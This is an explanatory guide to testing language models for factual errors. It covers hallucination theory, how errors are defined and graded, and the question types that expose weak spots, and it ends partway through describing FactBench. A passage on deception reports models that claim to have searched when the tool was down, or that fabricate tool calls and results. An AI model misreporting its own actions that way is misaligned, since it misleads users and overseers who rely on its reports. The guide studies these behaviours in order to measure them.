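# Testing large language models for factual errors: how to design a quality-control test plan

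## Factual errors and what a test plan must do about them

Large language models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and people now ask them about medicines, tax, contracts and company rules. Anyone who releases a model therefore needs to know how often it states something false. Testing for factual errors means asking the model questions, comparing its answers with reliable references and counting the mistakes. A test plan sets out, before testing begins, how the testers will do this and what will happen if the model does badly.

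### How a language model produces text

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the design behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most rival chatbots use essentially the same design. These models process text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes the text so far, computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

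The model learns to do this in a stage called pre-training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model fills the gap almost at random. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, and over millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" become likely and most other words unlikely. The finished model consists of those weights and the code that runs them. It keeps no copy of the sentences and has no list of facts to consult. Because several continuations are usually plausible, the model chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

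Pre-training yields a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, and the weights shift towards the kind of answer that earns high ratings. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems repeatedly and get a reward for success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and to catch some of their mistakes in it. An operator may also connect the model to web search or supply documents with the question, so that the model continues a text that already contains relevant passages.

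All of this makes true answers more common, but none of it guarantees that a given sentence is true. Pre-training trains the model to produce likely text, and feedback trains it to produce answers that raters approve of. Search results can be wrong, or the model can misread them.

Cleaner training text would not remove the problem either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by turning the writer into a judge. Take any pre-trained model and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Now test this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half false ones. Its mistakes put a floor under the model's own error rate:

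error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The two subtracted terms are often small. Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pre-training tends to keep miscalibration (here, the gap between the probability the model gives to a certain set of statements and their real frequency) low. So wherever the judge does badly, the writer must too, even if every training document was correct. The judge does badly on a birthday that the training text never mentions, because there is no pattern to infer it from. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

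The floor applies to the model as it leaves pre-training, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly hasn't, because common tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, so a model scores better on average by guessing. This is still true of a model with web search whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

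### What counts as a factual error

In a test plan, a factual error is a statement in a model's answer that is false or not supported by the source the answer was meant to rely on. A plausible error of this kind is usually called a "hallucination."

The definition has two halves because some answers must be true of the world and others must report a source accurately. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but wrong as a report of the passage. To address this, the paper requires testers to state in advance which reference decides what is true, which part of it the model could see, and what rule applies when sources conflict.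 Each claim, meaning each statement that can be checked by itself, can then be marked true, false or unknown.

In one of their examples, a news article reports that a company had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. The model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The summary is checked only against the article, which outside information may not override. The revenue figure is true, and the other two claims are false.

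The definition used here is stricter than Liu and colleagues' on one point. Suppose an assistant has to answer from company documents and adds a detail that the documents neither confirm nor contradict. Liu and colleagues would mark the detail unknown and not count it as a hallucination. Here it counts as an error if the answer was meant to rely on the documents, because a reader will assume the detail came from them. Grounding means that the supplied documents support every claim in the answer.

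Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is factually wrong, since the latest Games were in Paris, but it is not a hallucination under their definition because it is consistent with the training data. *Innovation* (2026) goes further with a theoretical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

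A quality-control plan should count errors by checking answers against the world or the source, and diagnose their causes afterwards. The person who asked about the Olympics got a wrong answer whatever the cause, and most organisations that test a model can't inspect its training data. There is still a decent argument for the narrower usage, because different causes need different remedies. A model that invents things needs to learn to abstain, while a model with old knowledge needs newer sources.

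### Faults that resemble factual errors

An outdated statement is a factual error if the answer presents it as current. Testers should still label it as outdated, because it needs a different fix from other factual errors.

Omissions are harder to classify as errors, because an answer can mislead without containing a false claim. An answer that correctly recommends a painkiller but leaves out that it is dangerous with the reader's other medicine has an error rate of zero. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines omission as the absence of important clinical information that the reference text contained and that safe care required. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, measures both precision and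 completeness. Precision is the number of accurate claims divided by the total number of claims in the answer. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. In a hypothetical case where the expected answer has eight claims and the model gives four of them correctly and nothing else, precision is 100% and completeness is 50%. A test plan should therefore count omissions separately, because reporting only the share of wrong claims makes a model that says little look better than it is.

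Some claims are hard to check because the evidence is missing or the sources disagree. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader, a model with web access, could mark a claim true, false or unsure. The way testers count the unsure claims can change the error rate considerably. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 20 are false and 50 are unsure. The error rate is 2% if all the unsure claims turn out to be true and 7% if they all turn out to be false. Reporting the unsure claims separately takes no extra work and lets readers see both rates.

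Opinions have no reference answer, so they do not count as factual errors, and neither does fiction that the user asked for. A false factual premise in an opinion is still an error. For example, the model makes an error if it calls a book "the finest of her novels" when the author wrote only one.

OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. Suppose a model writes that it has checked a register when its search tool was down. The claim is false, so it counts as a factual error. Judging whether it is also deceptive requires logs and reasoning that a fact-checker doesn't normally see, which is a good reason to test for deception separately. In one such test, OpenAI sets a task that would normally require search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts the final messages that don't mention this. At maximum reasoning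 effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### Hard cases

A definition earns its keep on awkward examples, and testers will meet all of the following within the first few hundred answers.

Suppose a permit cost £80 last year and costs £90 now. If the model answers that it costs £80, the claim is false, though "Last year the permit cost £80" would have been true. So testers have to judge a claim as of the day the model made it, and every reference answer needs a date as well as a source.

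Rules that vary by place cause more argument. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. If someone asks about the whole country and a model says the turn is legal without mentioning any exception, the answer is false. The answer is harder to judge if the person was in New York but never said so. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis because the prompt and response alone cannot settle them. To avoid this problem, a test plan should either name the place in the question or make the exception a required part of the reference answer.

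A true statement with an invented citation counts as two claims. The statement is true, but the implied claim that a certain publication contains it is false, so the answer has one error in two claims. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* also separates incorrect and fabricated citations from false or outdated facts in its taxonomy of medical errors. In a court filing, an invented citation could easily be a worse error than a false statement.

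Bang and colleagues give a stranger example. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Games did take place in Paris, but the answer is an error because the question was about the document. The ideal answer would state that the document places the Games on Mars and that they were actually held in Paris, and both claims would pass.

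How to score hedged statements is the least settled question. For example, a model might reply that the Sydney Harbour Bridge probably opened in 1930, when it actually opened in 1932. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true", and they leave such a claim out of the count unless it carries a checkable probability. If testers applied this mechanically, a model that added "probably" to every claim would have no errors counted. A workable rule is to mark a false hedged claim wrong if it is the only answer the model gives, and to record the hedge beside it.

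### Major and minor errors

A wrong dose and a wrong middle initial are both factual errors, but a test plan that weighs them equally will measure risk poorly. An error is major if someone who believed it could reach a wrong conclusion on the point they asked about, or act in a way that harms them. It is minor if the answer to their question is still correct. This classification depends on how the model is used. IMDA points out that hallucination matters little in a poetry app but could do real harm in a medical chatbot or an immigration screening tool.

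The severity of errors gets less attention than their frequency. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the models' errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers 100 emergency visits and two models that are now old, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Reviewers counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately, and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average could still include a few dangerous errors, so testers should report the number of major errors on its own.

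### Questions, claims and responses

Testers can count errors by question, claim or response. Counting by question suits short factual questions, where the model's answer either matches the reference answer or doesn't. A long answer contains many claims, so testers can calculate a claim-level error rate by dividing the number of wrong claims by the number checked. The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one error, or at least one major error if testers choose to count only those.

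The claim-level and response-level error rates can differ widely. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, each answer has ten claims, and errors are independent. The probability that all ten claims are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so about 18% of answers contain an error. In general, for a claim-level rate p and n claims per answer, the response-level rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the same 2% claim-level rate and 30 claims per answer, the response-level rate is about 45%.

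Real errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name can get half of a biography wrong, and models make more mistakes on obscure topics than on familiar ones. A given number of wrong claims therefore affects fewer answers than it would if errors were independent. In the table, which uses invented numbers, every row has 200 wrong claims across 1,000 answers of ten claims each, a claim-level error rate of 2%.

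| How the 200 wrong claims fall | Answers with an error | Response-level error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One to an answer | 200 | 20% |
| Independently | about 183 | 18% |
| Two to each affected answer | 100 | 10% |
| Ten to each affected answer | 20 | 2% |

The independent case is near the top of the range, so the formula is more useful as a cautious upper estimate than as a forecast. Testers who want the response-level rate should measure it directly.

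The claim-level and response-level error rates can even move in opposite directions. If a new version halves the claim-level rate from 2% to 1% but writes 30 claims per answer instead of ten, 26% of its answers will contain an error, up from 18%, assuming errors are independent. In OpenAI's published figures, both rates fell, but by different amounts. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main had a claim-level error rate 26% lower than the older GPT-4o's and 44% fewer responses with a major error. For gpt-5-thinking compared with OpenAI o3, the reductions were 65% and 78%. If errors were independent and answers stayed the same length, the response-level rate should fall by slightly less than the claim-level rate. It fell by more, which suggests that major errors declined faster than minor ones (the claim-level figure includes both), that answers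 contained fewer claims, or that the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer answers. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

The phrase "hallucination rate" covers all three units. In one place in the GPT-5 card, it means the share of claims that contain an error. Elsewhere in the card, in the results for a set of short questions called SimpleQA, it evidently means the share of questions answered wrongly, since gpt-5-thinking has 55% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate, which leaves about 5% for abstentions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports a response-level hallucination rate. The review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different models and tasks must explain part of that spread, but nobody can say how much unless the studies share a definition and a unit.

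### What a test plan contains

The most familiar way to test a model is a benchmark, which IMDA describes as a set of prompts, a metric and an evaluator that applies the metric. The score describes the model's performance on those prompts, and results can vary considerably between prompt sets. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rates were over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but roughly 30% lower on two other sets. OpenAI says it chose all three sets to provoke errors, so the rates do not show how often users encounter errors in ordinary use.

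A score showing that 4% of answers contain an error also does not settle whether to release the model, or what to do if the figure is 6% next spring. A test plan may use benchmarks, but it also includes commitments that the developer makes in advance. The example below is an invented assistant that answers tenants' questions about rental deposits.

| Part of the plan | What it fixes | Invented example |
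|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, its instructions, tools and sources; the users and topics; the definition of an error | Deposit rules in one country, in two languages, answered from the official guidance |
| Questions | Where they come from, how many per topic, and a reference answer with source and date for each | 600 questions, most of them from real enquiries |
| Grading | Who or what decides, in which unit, and how to treat severity, unsure verdicts and abstentions | A model checks every claim; a housing lawyer reviews a sample |
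| Pass mark | The result the model must reach | Major errors in at most 2% of answers, and none on legal deadlines |
| Schedule | When to test again | Before release, after any change to the model or the guidance, and every month |
| Response to failure | Who acts, and how | The product owner blocks release, the team repairs the fault and retests with new questions |

IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, partly to stop them from adjusting the thresholds to fit the results. It also allows them to revise a threshold afterwards with proper justification, for instance because a later safeguard will catch some of the errors. This is reasonable because the first threshold is often a guess, but it also makes it easy to pass a failing model. The plan should therefore name the person who may change a threshold, require a written reason, and keep the original threshold on record.

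## Where language models are prone to error

Language models make most of their mistakes on a few kinds of question. Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong but 40% of questions about recently changed rules, and 5% of user questions are about such rules. Its overall error rate is about 3%, which looks tolerable, and a random sample of 600 questions would include only about 30 on the changed rules. A test plan therefore needs to include questions aimed at each known weakness and report the results for each one separately.

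It helps to pair each of these questions with an easier one that differs in only one respect, such as the language or how famous the person in the question is. The gap between the two error rates then measures the effect of that difference, not just the general difficulty of the questions.

### Rare facts

Birthdays, case numbers and dissertation titles are arbitrary facts that no one could work out from a pattern. For such facts, the error floor that Kalai and colleagues proved implies, for example, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not cover questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

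The floor depends on facts the model has seen only once because their frequency can be used to estimate how often unseen facts would appear in new data. This method goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people who appear only once, a mention removed at random has a 20% chance of concerning someone who appears nowhere else in the set. So if more mentions arrive from the same source, roughly 20% of them should concern somebody new.

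Because pre-training keeps miscalibration low, about a fifth of the birthdays the model states will belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. It could abstain instead, but if it abstained much more often than the training text does, it would no longer be calibrated. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

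error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers available per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples. Suppose 20% of facts are seen once, there are 364 wrong dates, and N is 100 million, an invented figure. The second term is then about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the floor is 18% before subtracting miscalibration. If N is 1 million instead, the third term rises to almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8%.

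The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The more questionable assumption is that each right answer is random and independent of all the others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to a corresponding assumption in the 2023 proof, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They argue that in science, known results make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If a model draws on candidates that each have an even chance of being true, it will average one true new statement for every false one. Known facts also make some answers to many everyday questions more likely than others. For example, a model that has never seen a certain library's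 opening hours can guess them from other libraries' hours and will often be right.

*Innovation* objects that one version of the 2023 bound has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound gives no information. Kalai and Vempala avoid this only by adding an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records at a time and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction of the relationship, but its strength varied a lot between types of model and data, so testers can't use it to predict an error rate.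 Miao and Kearns also cut errors by up to 40% by deliberately making the models less calibrated, which they did by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples.

Finished assistants can abstain, but how often they do changes from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when it answers factual questions without search, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Such changes are a good reason to retest rare facts with every new version.

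Testers who don't work for the developer can't count how often a fact appears in the training text, but they can use the number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page as a substitute. To expose the weakness on rarely mentioned facts, they can ask for the same detail, such as year of birth, about people whose pages get many views and people whose pages get few.

### Facts the model holds but fails to recall

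Rare facts cause errors even when the model has learned them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set out to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but couldn't produce when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a model with web search to write ten questions about each:

- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. It gets the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, usually about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it.
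- Four questions test recall without that text. Two run in the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?), each in two phrasings.
- The last four are multiple-choice versions.

Thirteen models answered every question without search, eight times with a reasoning stage and eight times without one. A fact counts as stored if the model answers either of the first two questions correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions by the same standard.

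The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with reasoning.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, but it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Recall also fell when questions reversed the direction in which the article stated a fact, from 82.9% of stored facts to 74% for GPT-5. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the link in both directions.

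Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall questions, which is much harder. A model that has a 93% chance of passing each recall question, independently of the others, would pass all four for only 75% of facts, though most people would call it 93% accurate. The gaps between popular and rare facts are more convincing, because the same rule applied to both. The results also come entirely from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A model may never have stored less prominent facts, such as a small company's returns policy.

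If a model can pick the right answer from a list but can't produce it unaided, more reasoning may help, but if it can do neither, it probably needs a source. Testers should use the same reasoning setting that users will get, since reasoning more than halved the failures here.

### Recent changes and local rules

A model's training text ends at a knowledge cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff was June 2026, so the model was already a couple of months out of date when Anthropic published its system card on September 1. Models can also get changes made shortly before the cutoff wrong, because most of the training text still gives the old information.

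Language models still make factual errors when they can search the web. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of six chatbots with search switched on, run by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The institute wrote 20 questions for each of ten US states and asked every chatbot each question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and analysts compared the answers with reference answers compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the answers to these 15 questions were accurate and complete, about 12% were outdated or wrong, and 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed. Only the outdated or wrong answers are factual errors in the sense used here.

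Many of the errors came from rules that had changed. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject an otherwise valid postal ballot just because the voter misdated the envelope. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that officials can't verify, but five of the six models gave the older deadline of five business days.

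Questions about recently changed rules are easy to write and grade. Testers list rules that have changed in the past two or three years, ask for the current value without hinting at a change, and record the old value next to the reference answer. If the model gives the old value, they know the answer is outdated and not invented. Rules from the same source that haven't changed make a good comparison.

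Local rules are also hard because there is more text about the usual rule than about the exceptions, and many local rules depend on conditions that are left out of short answers. In Ohio, which has layered rules and has changed some of them recently, 28% of answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 7% in Georgia. On the question of whether an Ohio voter who had missed the change-of-address deadline could still vote, seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong, often because they oversimplified which polling place the voter should use.

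Comparing models' scores on the same questions may help explain their errors. On questions about Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the models' scores were fairly close together. On questions about North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information about Arizona was hard for any model to find, while for North Carolina some models were better than others. This inference is tentative because each model answered each question only once per language. Still, running a second model on the same questions is an easy way to check whether the problem lies in the sources.

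Other election tests have found higher error rates. The British think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbot answers, including a wrong election date and an invented candidate, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. The three tests used different questions and different sets of chatbots, so these rates aren't closely comparable with ISD's 12%. ISD's figure also isn't a national average, because ISD chose states with recent changes, lawsuits and controversies.

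### Weaker languages

Models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, and they may fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. ISD asked models the same questions in English and Spanish, which isolates the effect of language well. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped by 7 points, while Meta's Muse Spark dropped by 23.

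Nearly two-thirds of the overall decline came from incomplete or unclear answers, so a test that counted only factual errors would have missed most of the problem. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong rose from 12% to 18%. Answers that cited no sources did especially badly. Only about a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. This was probably because the model hadn't searched, although the study can't show that searching would have fixed those answers.

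Spanish has a great deal of text online, so models may well make more errors in languages with less. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the questions were collected. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, reports 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure", which leaves about a third correct. The same model got 70.2% right on a set of short factual questions in English. The two sets contain different questions, so language can't account for the whole gap.

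Testers should have a native speaker write each question as people would ask it. Literal translation caused some of the problems in ISD's test, where Spanish answers confused polling places with county election offices.

### False premises, misconceptions and false claims

Language models can make errors by accepting a false premise in a question. If someone asks in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the right answer is that she won only two. But most questions in the training text have true premises, so the most likely continuation is a year. Claude Mythos Preview handled 80% of Anthropic's false-premise questions honestly, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each false-premise question in a test needs a matching question with a true premise, such as in which year Curie won her second prize, because otherwise a model that disputed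 every premise would get a perfect score.

Language models also repeat popular misconceptions, even when the question isn't misleading, because the false answer is common in their training text. The best-known test of this is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people would answer each question wrongly because of a false belief. For example, one asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, which many believe causes arthritis. To make the test hard, the researchers first wrote questions and dropped most of those that GPT-3 reliably got right, then used what they had learned to write more. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

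TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pre-training has reduced errors of this kind, and the questions have been public long enough that a model may have memorised the answers. The design is still worth copying with misconceptions from the assistant's field. For the invented tenant-advice assistant, one might be that a landlord can keep part of the deposit for ordinary wear and tear.

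New falsehoods are harder to handle because at first a model may find only the false version. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published on the subject, so publishing a correction online isn't enough to fix the answers.

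ISD's results look much better. Five of its 20 questions per state were built on false or misleading claims and worded to lead the model. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1–2%. They did best on specific stories of past election fraud, which journalists had already debunked, and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may not refute new or very local claims as often, and Full Fact's findings support this. Testers should therefore take some claims from the current week's fact checks, and add true claims about the same events so that a model can't pass by denying everything.

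### Invented citations and missing sources

A citation has a predictable form and arbitrary contents, so a model can easily produce one that looks right but is false. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001. GPT-4o named the right university and roughly the right subject, while DeepSeek and Llama gave other wrong titles and also got the university wrong. These are only three answers from older models, but they illustrate why checkers can't rely on plausibility.

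To expose this weakness, testers can ask for sources on narrow topics, including some on which no suitable publication exists. They should look up every source the model names to check whether it exists and supports the claim.

Models also invent things when the material they need is absent. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a contract but forget to attach it, or ask the model to query a database it can't reach. Such a request looks like the start of a successful exchange, and a summary or a table of results is the natural continuation. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 500 prompts that needed an unavailable tool and 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model invented nothing in 84.8% of the first set and 93.8% of the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26% on the first set. Earlier models had often written fake tool calls and fake results.

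Questions that rely on a missing file or tool are among the easiest to write, since testers only have to remove the file or switch off the tool in an ordinary task. The right answer is always to point out what is missing. These questions are particularly valuable for testing an assistant that answers from documents, because search tools sometimes fail in use.

### Rewording the same question

A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. ISD found an example in Utah, where postal ballots have a field for four digits of identification. Voters are supposed to fill it in, but officials can still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four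 of those nine explained the signature check. A tester who had asked only the direct question would have concluded that the models had the rule right.

Calderon and colleagues, however, compared questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. The two findings are compatible, because Utah's broader questions changed the task as well as the wording, and a test of overall performance can miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each of four wordings may get the same 80 right every time, or it may miss a different 20 in each wording and get only 20 right in all four.

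Testers should write several versions of at least some questions: a plain one, one phrased as a worried user might put it, one in reverse and one inside a broader request. They should also run each version several times, because answers to the same wording can vary by chance. If the answers are steady within each version but differ between versions, the wording is responsible. Testers should report the share of facts that the model gets right in every version alongside the average.

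The table matches each weakness with a type of question and an easier comparison.

| Weakness | Question that exposes it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | A date, name or number for an obscure person or case | The same detail for a famous one |
| Failed recall | A fact asked in reverse, without context | The direct question, or a multiple-choice version |
| Recent changes | The current value of a rule that changed on a known date | An unchanged rule from the same source |
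| Local rules | A question that names a place with an exception | The same question for a place with the usual rule |
| Weaker languages | A question as a native speaker would ask it | The same question in English |
| False premises | A question that assumes something untrue | The same question with a true assumption |
| Popular misconceptions | A question with a common but false answer | A question in the same field with no common false answer |
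| False claims in circulation | A claim from this week's fact checks | A true claim about the same event |
| Invented citations | A request for a source on a narrow topic | A request for a well-known source |
| Missing source or tool | A task with the file removed or the tool switched off | The same task with the file or tool available |
| Unstable knowledge | One fact in several wordings, including inside a broader request | One wording, repeated |

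## Choosing which questions to ask

An error rate describes a model's answers to a particular population of questions, and it can vary greatly between populations. In August 2025, OpenAI published several rates for gpt-5-thinking. With web search, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates between 0.7% and 1.0% on three public question sets, also with search. Without search, the model got 40% of SimpleQA's short questions wrong. Some of this spread comes from differences in search, grading and whether claims or questions were counted, but none of these figures is the model's general error rate.

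Testers have to decide whose questions they care about before they collect any. They can sample questions from ordinary use, pick hard questions, or replay conversations in which users reported wrong answers.

### Ordinary use

Only a random sample of what people actually ask can estimate how often users get a wrong answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse, and had a grader with web access look for major and minor errors. All four models are now old, but the results are still among the clearest of their kind:

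| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Shorter answers explain only a little of why the response-level rate fell faster than the claim-level rate. Counting wrong claims as well as the correct ones in the last column, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 7.5. If errors were independent, roughly 70% of o3's answers and 29% of gpt-5-thinking's would contain an error of some kind, a fall of 58%. The share with a major error actually fell by 78%.

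A sample of real conversations shows how people use one product at one time, so ChatGPT's mix of questions would be a poor guide to what patients ask a hospital's assistant. An organisation that hasn't released a product has no conversations to sample, so it has to use the nearest substitute, such as emails to its helpline. The match will be imperfect, because people ask a chatbot things they wouldn't put in an email.

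Testers also have to decide whether to include prompts that call for few or no checkable claims, such as requests for a poem or a friendlier version of a letter. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted about 150,000 real prompts and found that only 45.8% called for an answer that a web search could verify. Suppose 4% of all answers contain an error and 46% of prompts call for checkable facts. The error rate among the answers that could contain one is then almost 9%. Testers can report either rate, but they have to make clear which one they are giving.

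### Hard questions

Good models answer most ordinary questions correctly, so testers who use only a random sample spend most of their effort confirming right answers. Hard questions produce more errors for the same effort, which makes it easier to compare models and find out what goes wrong. Testers can write hard questions that target known weaknesses, or start with a large pool of questions and keep the ones that models get wrong.

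FactBench is an example of filtering. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots, and narrowed it down as follows:

1. They took the opening messages of English conversations and cleaned them, which left 294,333 distinct prompts.
2. A clustering program grouped the prompts into 382 topics. It couldn't place 142,702 of them, and the researchers dropped these as too specific.
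3. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, picked out the prompts whose answers a web search could verify, about 70,000.
4. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt for clarity, relevance to many users, interest, and whether a language model could be expected to answer it. About 4,200 prompts passed.
5. Llama 3 70B split the chatbots' answers into claims, searched the web and marked each checkable claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable.
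6. The researchers selected the 1,000 prompts with the highest hallucination scores and inspected them by hand.

They calculated the hallucination score of an answer as:

score = (unsupported claims + ½ × undecidable claims) ÷ √(all checkable claims)

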